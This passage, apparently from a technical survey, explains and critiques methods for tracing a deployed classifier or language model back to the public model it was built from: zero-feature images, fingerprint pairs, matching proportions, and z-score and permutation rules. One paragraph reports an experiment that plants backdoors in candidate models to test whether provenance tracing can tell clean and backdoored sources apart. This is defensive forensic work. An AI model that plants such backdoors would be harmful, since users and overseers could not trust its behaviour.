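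The proposed cause is also what the fingerprint exploits. During training, a network's weights come to respond mainly to the few directions in which familiar features vary. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside those directions, so the weights pass on less of them. The signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. An unfamiliar image may weaken the signal to some extent in many models, whereas a zero-feature image is designed to do so in one source model.

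Wang and colleagues' results show a moderate effect of this kind. The wrong candidates' optimised images made some suspects less confident than any ordinary image had. The VGG-Face suspect averaged as little as 0.443 on them and the MobileNet suspect as little as 0.508, while none of the 700 ordinary images gave a value below 0.648. The averages were still more than four times the cut-off, although a few of the ten values in each average could have been much lower.

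Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. In a digit classifier, adversarial images produced larger features than ordinary digits and moved the predictions further from the constant. In a model that estimates age from faces, blurring moved the predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them away. Random noise and blurred photographs are therefore poor controls for a fingerprint test. The other candidates' fingerprints are better controls because the same optimiser made them for the same purpose. An investigator with only one candidate should make fingerprints for several unrelated public models and send those to the suspect too. If they also produce low values, the candidate's low score is weak evidence.

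### Uneven biases and extra layers

Even when an image produces zero features, uneven biases in the suspect can make its output uneven. Suppose a five-class suspect had twice as many training images for one class as for each of the others. If its biases reproduced that mix, the probabilities would be one third for that class and one sixth for each of the other four. G would then be 0.133, and the investigator would miss a genuine match.

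It is uncertain whether biases reproduce the label mix in practice. Kang and colleagues found that a network's accumulated biases closely matched the label mix, but one of the two datasets they used for this, CIFAR10, has the same number of images in every class. In their theoretical result for two classes, the bias depends on the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes, so it follows the overall mix only if those examples do. The biases Wang and colleagues measured don't settle the question either, at least for the face suspect, which had exactly 90 training images per person.

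A simple calculation suggests that the biases of a frozen suspect may stay small even when the data are unbalanced. When plain gradient descent takes a step on one image, it changes a logit for that image in proportion to ‖T(x)‖² + 1, where the first term comes from the weights and the 1 from the bias. If ‖T(x)‖² is 100, the bias accounts for only about 1% of the change. This is only a theoretical argument, and optimisers that rescale each step would alter the proportion. A builder might also set the initial biases to reflect the class frequencies, which would make them uneven from the start.

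Extra layers cause a similar problem. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues put two or three new layers on top of the copied ones, as many builders do. Zero-valued features then pass through the new layers and produce a fixed output that may strongly favour one class.

In both situations the output should be the same for every image whose features are zero, so the investigator can also compare the ten outputs. If one candidate's ten images all produce (0.33, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17), while the other candidates' images produce varied outputs, the agreement suggests a match even though G is above 0.1. Wang and colleagues didn't test this comparison, so it would need separate validation, with the same controls for suspects that give a constant output for any unusual image.

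### Sources whose features cannot reach zero

The method also works only if some image produces zero features in the source model. In the seven models that Wang and colleagues used, the last features come from units that output zero whenever their input is negative, or from averages of such units. The optimiser can reach zero features by making all their inputs negative.

Some newer models rescale their features at the end. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean from a list of d numbers and divides by their standard deviation, giving the list a length of √d. It then multiplies each number by a learned constant and adds another. The result can be all zeros only if the learned constants allow it. If all d numbers are equal, the standard deviation is zero and only the added constants remain, so the suspect's output is fixed but not necessarily even. A model that scales its features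 to length 1 can't produce a zero vector.

This could matter for current suspects because, as *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) notes, builders may start from ViT or CLIP as well as from older models such as VGG and ResNet. Standard versions of ViT apply layer normalisation at the end, and CLIP scales its features to length 1 before comparing images with text. The argument that such sources can't reach zero is mathematical, not a test result. Kang and colleagues found that signals from unfamiliar images also shrink in networks with layer normalisation, but they didn't try to drive the last features to zero.

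Before querying the suspect, the investigator can check whether the method works for a candidate, because the optimisation runs on a local copy of that candidate. If ‖T(x)‖ levels off well above zero, the method can't test the candidate. The investigator should then record it as untested, since a high G from its images wouldn't show whether it is the source.

### Services that return only a label

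*Examining the Threat Landscape* also points out that many real services return only the top label, which rules out computing G. The suspect then labels a zero-feature image with the class that has the largest bias, however small the margin. All ten images for the correct candidate should get that same label, but this is weak evidence because Chen and colleagues found that suspects often assign a single label to images of random noise too.

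## Fingerprinting when the suspect returns only a label

The Gini coefficient measures how a suspect divides its probability among the classes, and a single label doesn't show this division. If the investigator writes 1 for the returned class and 0 for the others, G always equals its maximum, 1 − 1/n. For the five-flower service that is 0.8, whether the suspect gave the sunflower class a probability of 99% or 21%.

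Labels can still show whether the suspect classifies two images the same way. For each candidate, Chen and colleagues make pairs of images that look different but have nearly the same features in that candidate. A suspect built on the candidate's frozen layers should give both images the same label. A suspect built from another source should compute different features for the two images, so their labels should match less often.

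### Making a fingerprint pair

Each pair starts with a natural image x, such as an ordinary photograph. The investigator then looks for a synthetic image x′ that solves

minimise ‖T(x′) − T(x)‖₂ over all images x′ with pixel values from 0 to 255

where T gives the candidate's features. This is the zero-feature optimisation with a different target, and the new target removes three of that method's difficulties. If the builder adds several new layers, identical features still produce identical outputs. Uneven biases affect both images equally. The target is also always within reach, because x itself has exactly those features, so the method can work on models whose features can't be zero. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, used pairs of this kind to identify a CLIP model as the source of classifiers for three different datasets.

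The original photograph is a perfect solution to the optimisation but a useless one, since any suspect gives the same label to two copies of one image. Chen and colleagues therefore start the optimiser far from x, at a uniform grey image. They use the tanh substitution from the zero-feature method, which turns the problem into

minimise ‖T(127.5 · (tanh(w) + 1)) − T(x)‖₂ over all w

Setting w to 0 makes every pixel 127.5, the middle of the range. Adam, a common optimiser that carries momentum from one step to the next, then runs for 30,000 steps. Carlini and Wagner had already described the substitution in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They warn that the simpler alternative, clipping pixels back into range after each step, can work poorly with momentum because it changes the image that the optimiser would otherwise continue from.

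Chen and colleagues check a finished pair by running the complete candidate, including its original final layer, on both images. They discard x′ if the top labels differ. This check is coarse because two images can share a label and still have different features. An investigator can also record the remaining distance between the two images' features and run the pair through the other candidates. If another candidate computes similar features for both images, the pair can't distinguish the two models.

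The choice of layer also matters. When Chen and colleagues matched the features of an early layer for a photograph of a plane, the plane remained visible in the synthetic image. Many suspects are likely to give two such images the same label because the images share so much visible detail. Deep layers produced abstract patterns that were more specific to one candidate.

Chen and colleagues need the candidate's weights to compute gradients, which tell the optimiser how to change each pixel. Fu and colleagues don't need the weights if the candidate's owner sells access to its features through an API. They estimate the gradient by querying the candidate with slightly shifted copies of the image and seeing how the features change. This takes a million queries for 50 synthetic images, which they estimate would cost at most $100 per candidate.

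### The matching proportion

The investigator sends both images of every pair to the suspect and computes

matching proportion = pairs that receive the same label twice / all pairs sent

The investigator proposes the candidate with the highest proportion as the source, or names no source if that proportion falls below a threshold. With 100 pairs for each of seven candidates, the test takes 1,400 queries. Using the same 100 photographs for every candidate reduces the total to 800, because the investigator sends them only once.

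### Seven candidates and 126 suspects

Chen and colleagues tested the method on seven candidates: DenseNet121, MobileNetV2, ResNet18, VGG16, VGG19 and two versions of AlexNet from different providers. They used each candidate to build classifiers for six datasets, covering cats and dogs, handwritten digits, faces and three collections of everyday objects. For each combination of candidate and dataset, they trained three suspects with different new layers, for a total of 126 suspects. They froze all the copied layers.

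With 100 pairs per candidate, the true source had the highest matching proportion for all 126 suspects. The method distinguished between the two AlexNets, so it detects more than a model's architecture. It also worked on weak classifiers, such as the suspects built on VGG16 for 100 kinds of object, which had an average accuracy of only 29.3%, because the fingerprint depends on the copied features rather than the suspect's accuracy.

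Some conditions of the experiment made the investigator's task easier. Every suspect's source was in the pool, and the investigator knew how to prepare images for the suspect and how many layers its builder had copied. The 21 face suspects also returned 40 yes-or-no attributes per image, which is much more information than one label.

Chen and colleagues relaxed one of these conditions by hiding the number of copied layers. They divided each candidate into blocks of layers and made pairs for several possible depths. Starting with the shallowest, they repeated the test at each depth until no candidate passed the threshold, and kept the last match. They still identified all 126 sources when the builder had left out the last block, but only 83 (65.87%) when the builder had left out the last two. They suggest that early layers extract generic details such as edges and textures, so removing the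 deep layers removes most of what distinguishes one source from another.

The margin between candidates depended on the number of classes. VGG19's pairs had matching proportions of 0.13, 0.04 and 0.08 on the three VGG16-based suspects with 100 classes, and 0.66, 0.76 and 0.86 on the three that separated cats from dogs. With two classes, even unrelated answers agree at least half the time if both images in a pair have the same chance of each label.

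### How many pairs, and which photographs

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with fewer pairs and with four kinds of natural image. The photographs came from VOC, a public collection of everyday scenes, and the random noise stood in for an investigator with no real images at all. The table gives the share of the 126 sources that they identified:

| Pairs per candidate | Photographs | Handwritten digits | Faces | Random noise |
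|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.68% | 42.06% | 45.24% | 19.84% |
| 2 | 61.11% | 57.94% | 57.94% | 29.37% |
| 5 | 84.13% | 69.84% | 80.95% | 42.06% |
| 10 | 95.24% | 80.95% | 89.68% | 50.79% |
| 20 | 97.62% | 84.92% | 96.83% | 57.14% |
| 50 | 100% | 90.48% | 99.21% | 62.70% |
| 100 | 100% | 96.03% | 100% | 65.08% |

Guessing among seven candidates would be right 14.3% of the time. With one pair per candidate, every matching proportion is either 0 or 1, so several candidates often tie for first place. More pairs separate the candidates, and with photographs most of the gain comes by the tenth pair.

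Random noise did much worse because the suspects often gave all the noise images the same label. Extra pairs then add little information, so 100 pairs of noise identified fewer sources than five pairs of photographs. Natural images work best when they resemble the images the suspect is meant to classify, because they draw out more of its labels. Chen and colleagues identified every digit classifier's source with 100 pairs made from digits, although digits did worse than photographs over the six tasks combined. An investigator usually knows what a service is for and can choose images to match.

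The zero-feature method needs 70 queries to test seven candidates, while testing them with 50 pairs each takes 700. Pairs gave competitive accuracy only above a budget of ten. The investigator therefore has reason to use the zero-feature method first if the service returns full probabilities and the source can produce zero features. Pairs are the better choice if the builder may have added several layers.

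### Matches that have nothing to do with the source

Some suspects return the same label for both images even though their features differ. In the extreme case that Chen and colleagues describe, the suspect returns "1" for every image. Every pair then matches, so all seven candidates have a matching proportion of 1 and the investigator learns nothing about the source.

A real suspect, a digit classifier built on VGG19, came close to this, with a matching proportion of 0.86 for AlexNet's pairs. Street photographs and synthetic patterns don't look like digits, so a classifier may put most of them in one class. If it gave 93% of the images the same label regardless of their content, about 0.93², or 86%, of pairs would match by chance.

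If the suspect gives label i to a share pᵢ of the images, unrelated answers agree with probability Σᵢ pᵢ², which is one minus the Gini impurity of the labels. This probability is 0.1 for ten equally common labels, but it rises quickly as one label becomes dominant.

The 0.86 did not cause a wrong identification in the experiment because VGG19's own pairs scored higher. But if VGG19 had been missing from the pool, AlexNet could have come first with a proportion that looks convincing on its own.

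Fu and colleagues' results also show how much the background level varies. They tested 18 classifiers with frozen layers, using 50 pairs for each of six candidates. They correctly identified the source of 16 classifiers and named no source for the other two. On a ten-class object classifier built on Microsoft's ResNet-34, the correct candidate scored 54% and the wrong ones 36% to 42%, a gap of six pairs between first and second place. On a classifier for 101 kinds of food built on CLIP, the correct candidate scored 2% and the others 0%, so the correct identification depended on a single pair. On a house-number classifier built on MobileNetV3, the correct candidate had the lowest score, 6%.

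### The supporting set

To deal with false matches, Chen and colleagues group the matching pairs by the label they received and remove the largest group. The remaining matches form the supporting set.

Suppose 86 of 100 pairs match on a digit classifier, with 81 labelled "1", three labelled "7" and two labelled "4". The supporting set has five members. If 60 pairs match and split by label into groups of 25, 20 and 15, the supporting set has 35. A suspect that always gives the same label has an empty supporting set, however many pairs the investigator sends.

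Chen and colleagues accept the best candidate only if its supporting set has at least

⌈log₂(1/α)⌉

members, where α is the chosen significance level and the brackets mean rounding up. For α = 0.01, log₂(100) is 6.64, so the requirement is seven. If the supporting set is too small, the investigator sends more pairs, up to a fixed budget.

The formula comes from testing the hypothesis that the suspect is a random classifier, one that assigns images to classes without having learned anything about them. In the proof, each answer is an independent draw with fixed class probabilities. Every class except the most probable one has a probability of at most one half. Given the labels of the natural images, the probability that the synthetic images repeat K labels from those classes is therefore at most (1/2)^K. The investigator doesn't know which class is the most probable, so they remove the largest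 group of matches. Requiring (1/2)^K to be at most α gives the formula.

A suspect also needs a minimum number of matches to pass, because the group removed must be at least as large as any that remains. A suspect with two classes needs at least 14 matches, seven for each label, so it cannot pass with ten pairs. A suspect with ten classes needs at least eight matches, and no suspect can pass with five pairs or fewer.

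### What the restriction buys

Chen and colleagues applied the rule to the same 126 suspects, again with α = 0.01. Every identification that passed was correct:

| Natural images, pairs per candidate | Right without the rule | Wrong without the rule | Accepted with the rule | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 | 120 | 6 | 32 | 88 |
| Photographs, 20 | 123 | 3 | 97 | 26 |
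| Photographs, 50 | 126 | 0 | 125 | 1 |
| Digits, 100 | 121 | 5 | 114 | 7 |
| Faces, 100 | 126 | 0 | 122 | 4 |
| Random noise, 100 | 82 | 44 | 41 | 41 |

The rule helped most with random noise, where it withheld all 44 wrong answers but also half the right ones. With 100 pairs made from photographs, all 126 identifications were correct and all passed.

With ten pairs of photographs, the rule withheld 94 answers, of which 88 were right. In their slides, Chen and colleagues call most of the results from small numbers of queries "invalid", but "weakly supported" would be more accurate, since the great majority named the correct source. For someone considering an accusation, it may still be worth giving up many right answers to avoid a few wrong ones.

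The rule's record is perfect, but all 126 suspects had their true source in the pool. The table therefore doesn't measure how often the rule would accept a wrong name when the source is missing, which is also when a high false match does the most damage.

### Why α is not the chance of a false accusation

Requiring seven supporting matches doesn't limit errors to 1%, even for random classifiers. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) describes a p-value as the probability, under a specified model, of a result "equal to or more extreme" than the one observed. Chen and colleagues' proof instead bounds the probability of one exact sequence of answers. Seven supporting matches can occur in many sequences, and the number of sequences grows with the number of pairs.

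A two-class suspect that returns either label at random with equal probability would match on about 50 of 100 pairs, roughly 25 for each label, and the smaller group would have about 22 members on average. This suspect would almost always pass a requirement of seven supporting matches. To limit its chance of passing to 1%, the investigator would have to require about 30. A random suspect with ten equally likely classes would have about ten matches in total, and it would still pass the requirement of seven more than half the time.

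Sending more pairs after a failure makes this worse. A supporting set can grow but never shrink, so a random suspect that keeps using at least two labels will pass if it is sent enough pairs. The requirement should therefore depend on the number of pairs, and an investigator can find a suitable value by simulating random suspects with the same number of classes.

A larger requirement wouldn't fix the more serious problem, which is that the test rejects the wrong hypothesis. It can show that a suspect isn't random, but not that the suspect derives from the best candidate. A competent classifier built on some other model isn't random either. It may give both images the same label because they share visible shapes, or because its true source computes features similar to the candidate's.

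VGG19's pairs on the cat-and-dog suspects built on VGG16 show how this could happen. Suppose 76 of 100 pairs match, 50 as "dog" and 26 as "cat". The supporting set then has 26 members, far more than seven, even though VGG19 isn't the source. If VGG16 were missing from the pool and VGG19 had the highest score, the rule would accept VGG19.

### Testing against a more relevant alternative

Checking for label bias needs no further queries. The investigator pairs each natural image with a synthetic image made from a different photograph and counts how often the suspect gives both the same label. If the original pairs match 86% of the time and the shuffled pairs 84%, almost all the agreement comes from the suspect's tendency to return certain labels. If the shuffled pairs match only 30% of the time, the suspect is responding to something that the two images in each original pair share. Repeating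 the shuffle many times shows how much the match rate for shuffled pairs varies by chance. Chen and colleagues didn't try this check, and it wouldn't show whether the shared property is the candidate's features or a visible outline.

Unrelated models provide a more direct comparison. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measure how often a suspect and a candidate produce the same next token (a word or piece of a word) after random prompts. They measure the same rate between the suspect and a set of control models, chosen because they serve a similar purpose to the candidate but are not the suspect's source. They report a match only if the candidate's rate is significantly higher than that of every control. In tests covering more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the method found 80% to 90% of the real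 derivations.

An image classifier has its own list of classes, so the investigator can't compare its labels directly with a candidate's. The investigator can instead use fingerprint pairs made for unrelated public models as controls, as in the zero-feature test. For the digit classifier above, AlexNet's 0.86 would be weak evidence that AlexNet is the source if the controls scored 0.80 to 0.88, and much stronger evidence if they all scored below 0.30.

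The meaning of a positive result depends on the controls. VGG19 could match a suspect built on VGG16 better than ResNet18, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 do, only because it is the closest relative in the comparison. The controls therefore need to include the candidate's near relatives.

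## Choosing among candidates from their match scores

After running the suspect on all the fingerprints, the investigator has one match score per candidate. The simplest rule is to name the candidate with the best score, but this names a source even when the suspect derives from none of the candidates. A careful investigator also checks how far the best score is ahead of the others and whether it is good enough in absolute terms.

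### Concentration over classes and over candidates

In the zero-feature method, a low G means that the suspect spreads its probability evenly over the classes for one candidate's images, which supports a match. An investigator could also compute G over the candidates' match scores. A high value would mean that a few candidates account for most of the total score, which might suggest that one of them stands out.

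Two papers come close to this second use. *RouteMark* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies models assembled from several separately fine-tuned parts, called experts. It compares each expert in a suspect model with every expert in the original. One dominant similarity means the expert was reused, and roughly uniform similarities mean it is new. *DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025) computes Gini coefficients over similarity scores, but the scores compare layers within a single language model. No published method appears to apply G across candidate sources, so the calculation here is only an illustration.

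Suppose one of seven candidates has a matching proportion (the share of fingerprint pairs that get the same label twice) of 0.9, and the other six have 0.1 each. With seven scores, the multipliers in the Gini formula run from −6 to 6, so the weighted sum is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 6 = 4.8. Dividing by the number of scores times their sum, 7 × 1.5, gives G = 0.457.

Chen and colleagues measure how far the leader stands out with a different statistic, the eccentricity:

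E = (highest score − second-highest score) / standard deviation of all the scores

They use it to describe how confident an identification is, not to decide whether to make one. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler relative, the gap between the two highest similarities without the division. The table compares G and E, using the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of scores:

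| Seven matching proportions | G over candidates | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, six at 0.1 | 0.457 | 2.65 |
| 0.09, six at 0.01 | 0.457 | 2.65 |
| 0.9, 0.9, five at 0.1 | 0.497 | 0 |
| 0.95, six at 0.80 | 0.022 | 2.65 |

Dividing every score by ten changes neither the Gini coefficient G nor the eccentricity, although the top candidate then matches on only 9% of its pairs. When two candidates tie for first place, eccentricity correctly falls to zero, but G rises from 0.457 to 0.497 even though naming one source has become harder.

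The last row could come from a suspect that gives most strange images the same label. G is then close to zero because all seven candidates have high scores, while eccentricity is as high as in the first row. Eccentricity is √7 whenever one score is above the rest and the rest are equal, however small the lead, even one pair in a hundred. Neither statistic can therefore replace a check on the scores themselves.

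### A minimum score

Chen and colleagues name no source if the highest matching proportion is below

max(1.5/c, 0.3)

where c is the number of classes the suspect has. If a suspect picks among c equally likely labels at random, the two images in a pair get the same label with probability 1/c, so the threshold has to be higher than that. The multiplier can't be above 2, because the threshold for a two-class suspect would then exceed 1.

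With many classes, 1.5/c becomes too lenient. For 100 classes it is 0.015, so two matches in 100 pairs would pass. To find a practical minimum, Chen and colleagues trained five clothing classifiers on each of their seven candidates. They drew three candidates at random as the pool, ran the identification and repeated this 20 times. With a minimum of 0.3, the method accepted most of the suspects whose source was in the pool and few of the others.

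The resulting threshold is 0.75 for two classes, 0.5 for three, 0.375 for four and 0.3 for five or more. The formula doesn't account for label bias. A cat-and-dog classifier that labels 90% of unfamiliar images "dog" matches on 82% of unrelated pairs, above the 0.75 threshold. AlexNet's false match of 0.86 on a digit classifier was nearly three times the 0.3 threshold for ten classes.

### What happened when the source was missing

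Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on 54 suspects that derived from none of the seven candidates. They had built 18 of these on GoogLeNet, a public image model that they left out of the pool, and trained the other 36 from scratch. The correct result in every case was no answer:

| Suspects | Correctly given no answer | Falsely attributed to a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 built on GoogLeNet | 13 | 5 (28%) |
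| 36 trained from scratch | 31 | 5 (14%) |
| All 54 | 44 | 10 (19%) |

With the same number of pairs, the method had ranked the true source first for all 126 suspects whose source was in the pool. That result doesn't measure how often the method names a false source for the other suspects, which happened for almost one in five. A false attribution for any of the 36 models trained from scratch would accuse a builder who hadn't copied anything.

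After this test, Chen and colleagues mainly consider pools that contain the source, which they describe as a common assumption. Research on language models often makes a similar assumption. According to *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), most earlier work assigns each text to one of a fixed list of models and reports performance as a single score. Some newer work drops the assumption. For example, *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) tries to identify the hidden model that a search system uses to find documents, and allows for the possibility that this model is not among the candidates.

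### Pre-trained Encoder Inference

Fu and colleagues judge the top-scoring candidate by how far its score is from the other candidates' scores, instead of by a fixed minimum. They call their method Pre-trained Encoder Inference. An encoder is a model whose features other builders reuse.

The method makes fingerprint pairs by estimating gradients from queries. It starts with ten photographs from VOC and, for each candidate, makes five synthetic images of 64 by 64 pixels per photograph. Each synthetic image starts as random noise and goes through 100 optimisation steps. Each step tries 100 random directions and queries the candidate twice per direction, for a total of a million queries per candidate, which costs $100. The suspect receives far fewer queries, since with six candidates it only has to label 300 synthetic images and the ten photographs.

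A candidate's score is its matching proportion over these 50 pairs. Fu and colleagues then convert each score into a z-score:

z = (candidate's score − mean of all the scores) / sample standard deviation of all the scores

A candidate is named as the source only if it is the only one with z above 1.7. This threshold was chosen because a standard normal variable exceeds it 4.45% of the time, just under the customary 5%.

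This rule produced the 16 correct identifications and two null answers from the previous section. In one null case, the correct candidate came first, with 15 matches out of 50 against 12 for the runner-up, but its z was only 1.54. Fu and colleagues also retrained the new layers five times for each of the 18 combinations and found no false attributions. Changing the number of new layers from one to four made little difference in the two combinations they tested.

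The method also worked on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA returns text instead of a class, so Fu and colleagues asked it to rate from 0 to 1 how similar each synthetic image was to its photograph. All seven candidates were versions of CLIP or its open reimplementation, OpenCLIP. The correct one scored 0.73, for a z of 1.88, and the others scored 0.57 to 0.66. When they removed the correct version, the highest z was 1.52, so the method identified no source.

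In two test cases, JPEG compression of the incoming images brought every candidate's z below 1.7. Enlarging the synthetic images to 512 by 512 pixels before sending them was enough to restore both identifications.

### False names from one or two matches

Fu and colleagues removed the correct candidate from the pool for each of the six classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images of ten kinds of object, and the method named a wrong source for one of them. This result contradicts the claim in their introduction that the method never makes a false attribution, even when the source is missing from the pool.

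The published scores show how weak the evidence was for naming Hugging Face's ResNet-50 as the source. The suspect derived from Hugging Face's ResNet-34. When that model was left out of the pool, the ResNet-50 had one match in 50 and the other four candidates had none. That single match produced a z of 1.79, which was enough to pass.

The same calculation can be done for the other 12 classifiers, since removing a candidate doesn't change the remaining scores. It gives one more false name, Microsoft's ResNet-50, which passes with four matches in 50 and a z of 1.73 for a food classifier built on Hugging Face's ResNet-50. The total is then two false names for 18 suspects. For seven of the other suspects, all five remaining candidates have equal scores, so the standard deviation is zero and z is undefined.

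These scores also allow a comparison with Chen and colleagues' threshold, which is 0.3 for all 18 classifiers:

| Rule | Correct names, source in the pool | No answer, source in the pool | False names, source removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one z above 1.7 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest score at least 0.3 | 11 | 7 | 1, plus a four-way tie at 0.3 |
| Both conditions | 10 | 8 | 0 |

The two rules fail on different suspects. The z rule can identify a source from a single match, while the threshold accepts a wrong candidate with a 42% match score even when the other scores are nearly as high. Requiring a candidate to pass both rules removes all the wrong identifications in this small set, but it also loses six correct ones that the z rule would have made. An investigator would have to confirm this on new suspects. The 0.3 limit also came from fingerprints with exact gradients, and the estimated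 gradients here may have produced weaker matches.

### How the size of the pool limits z

The leader's own score is part of the mean and the standard deviation, which puts a ceiling on z. Suppose the leader is d above the mean of N scores. The other N − 1 scores must then be d/(N − 1) below the mean on average, and the standard deviation s is smallest when they are all equal. In that case

s² = (d² + d²/(N − 1)) / (N − 1) = d² · N / (N − 1)²

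so the largest possible value of z = d/s is

(N − 1) / √N

With four candidates the maximum is 1.5, so no result could pass the 1.7 cut-off, even if one candidate matched on every pair and the other three on none. With six candidates the maximum is 2.04, which appears repeatedly in Fu and colleagues' results because the wrong candidates often had identical scores.

A tie for first place lowers the highest z a candidate can reach. If two of six candidates tie for the highest score and the other four share a lower one, both leaders have a z of 1.29. The rule then returns no answer, even if both leaders matched on every pair.

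The size of the pool also affects the rate of false names. The last column below assumes that every candidate is wrong and that their scores are independent draws from one normal distribution:

| Candidates | Largest possible z | z of two tied leaders | Chance that some candidate passes 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.10 | 3% |
| 6 | 2.04 | 1.29 | 12% |
| 7 | 2.27 | 1.46 | 18% |

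The 4.45% false-positive rate that Fu and colleagues give would apply to one score compared with a mean and standard deviation known in advance, not to the chance that the whole procedure names an innocent candidate. Real scores aren't normally distributed, particularly when most are zero, so the last column is only a guide to how strongly the rate depends on N.

An investigator could also get a name instead of "no answer" by adding irrelevant models to the pool. If one of four candidates matches on 10% of its pairs and the others on none, its z is 1.5. Adding three more candidates with no matches raises that z to 2.27, although the suspect's answers to the original fingerprints haven't changed. The investigator should therefore fix the pool before seeing any scores and set the cut-off for that number of candidates.

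### Candidates that are nearly the same model

Public models often come in several closely related versions. Chen and colleagues tested a difficult case by fine-tuning copies of three clean candidates to plant backdoors in them. They then built 27 suspects on the backdoored models and 27 on clean ones. Each suspect had six candidate sources, three clean and three backdoored. The method identified the correct source for 19 of the suspects built on backdoored models (70%) and 15 of those built on clean ones (56%).

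Both figures are well above the 17% expected from picking one of six candidates at random. They are less impressive if the method had already narrowed the candidates to the right clean model and its backdoored copy, because guessing between the two would be right half the time. Someone tracing a backdoor needs to tell these two versions apart. If all the errors came from confusing them, the method would have linked 12 of the 27 clean suspects to a backdoored source.

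A high similarity may not mean that one model copied the other's weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared 32 language models and grouped the pairs by their documented relationship. The group with the highest average similarity contained only pairs that share no parameters. Pairs with no known relationship still had an average similarity of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, which *TokenPrint* attributes to words and statistical patterns that modern language models share.

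When two closely related candidates both score far above the rest, it is most useful to conclude that the suspect probably derives from one of them. The investigator can support this conclusion by treating the pair as one candidate and comparing its score with those of the unrelated models. This may be enough for an owner who published both versions, but if they belong to different companies, it isn't enough to accuse either one.

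### Testing many candidates

Testing each candidate separately produces more false matches as the pool grows. With a 5% error rate per test, the chance of at least one false match rises from the 30% calculated earlier for seven independent tests to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) for 20. Dividing the error rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% per candidate, keeps that chance below 5%.

This correction works even if the tests aren't independent, but only if each test has a 0.25% error rate. A suspect that gives almost every strange image the same label can match all 20 candidates because of that bias. If the calculation behind the 0.25% ignores the bias, a stricter cut-off may not help.

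Qiu and colleagues measured how pool size affects provenance testing of language models by applying four existing tests to each candidate. As the pool grew, all four tests became less accurate on models without a source in it. Recall for one of them, REEF, fell to about 0.1 with 50 candidates. They explain that a single false match is enough to flag a model as derived. They define recall as the share of derived models that a test correctly flags, but their explanation makes sense only if recall here means the share of independent models that the test correctly leaves unflagged.

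### Answers that name a set of sources

Qiu and colleagues propose a method that returns a set of possible sources, which may be empty. It tests the candidates together:

1. Send the same prompts to the suspect and every candidate. For each prompt, record a distance of 0 if a candidate produces the same next token as the suspect and 1 if it doesn't.
2. Find the candidate whose average distance is furthest below the average for the pool, relative to its variability from prompt to prompt.
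3. Shuffle the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which some candidate stands out at least as much as the real leader.
4. If the p-value is at most α, for example 0.05, move the leader into the answer set and repeat the test on the remaining candidates. Otherwise stop.

Suppose two of seven candidates match the suspect on 90% of prompts and the other five on 10%. Given enough prompts, the procedure removes one of the top two, then the other because its score still stands out, and stops when only the five equal scores remain. It returns the top two as a set, whereas the z rule gives no answer because they are tied.

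Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 455 language models from Hugging Face. With 50 candidates, two of which were true ancestors, the set it selected contained both ancestors 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 members. In a separate comparison that included suspects with no source in the pool, its accuracy was above 0.95 for every pool size. Larger pools sometimes caused errors when they included models from the same family as the true source.

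The paper proves that, as the number of prompts grows, the set contains every true source with probability at least 1 − α. This limits missed sources, but someone considering an accusation cares more about models wrongly included in the set. A set of all 50 candidates would satisfy the guarantee but would not help identify the source.

The proof also defines the true sources as the candidates with the smallest expected distance, so it covers several sources only if they are equally close to the suspect. A parent and a grandparent usually aren't equally close, and Qiu and colleagues themselves found that similarity declines with each generation.

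In the procedure itself, α instead limits how often the test falsely names another candidate when all the remaining ones are equally distant from the suspect. The experiments fit this reading, because raising α made the method worse on pools without a source and better on pools with one. But unrelated models are rarely all equally distant from a suspect, so the actual rate of false names has to be measured on known cases.

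An image investigator could adapt the method by using the same photographs for every candidate and recording a distance of 0 when a fingerprint pair matches and 1 when it doesn't. A suspect that always returns one label would give every candidate the same distances, so no candidate would stand out and the set would be empty. This adaptation is untested and would have much less data. Qiu and colleagues used 100,000 prompts and found that results levelled off somewhere between 15,000 and 70,000, whereas the image methods use 50 to 100 pairs per candidate.

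### Families are easier to recover than parents

Radwan (2026), in *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, tested how precisely similarity can place a vision model in its family tree. The method compares two models' features directly, so it needs more access than an investigator has when the suspect is behind an API. It separated families well, with a median similarity of 0.669 for pairs from the same family and 0.547 for unrelated pairs.

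Finding the exact parent was much harder. In a test on eight models derived from known parents, the most similar candidate was the true parent for only four. Copies stored at lower precision were easy to trace, and models derived from ResNet-50 also matched their parent well. But models derived from EfficientNet-B0 were most similar to MobileNetV3, a model with a related design, and removing 90% of a model's weights also prevented a correct match. Radwan also tried to detect models made by merging two parents, and identified both parents in one of six cases.

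Eight models are too few for a reliable error rate, but *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) found a similar pattern in image generators. It usually traced lightly modified generators to their base model but rarely traced those heavily fine-tuned for a new style. Its AUC for family membership was 0.92.

A similarity score also can't show which model derives from which, because it is the same in both directions. If model A resembles model B, A may derive from B, B may derive from A, or both may derive from a third model. *Witness Overlap* (2026) therefore treats provenance as two tasks, first finding the family and then using the models' weights to work out which model descends from which. Radwan also tried a weight-based test and got the direction right for three of four pairs. An investigator with only black-box access can't run such tests on the suspect and may need other evidence, such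 as release dates, to show which model came first.

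## Fingerprints that do not depend on copied layers

Zero-feature images and image pairs both test whether the suspect contains layers copied from the source. An extracted model has no copied layers, and training it on the source's answers does not make its features match the source's.

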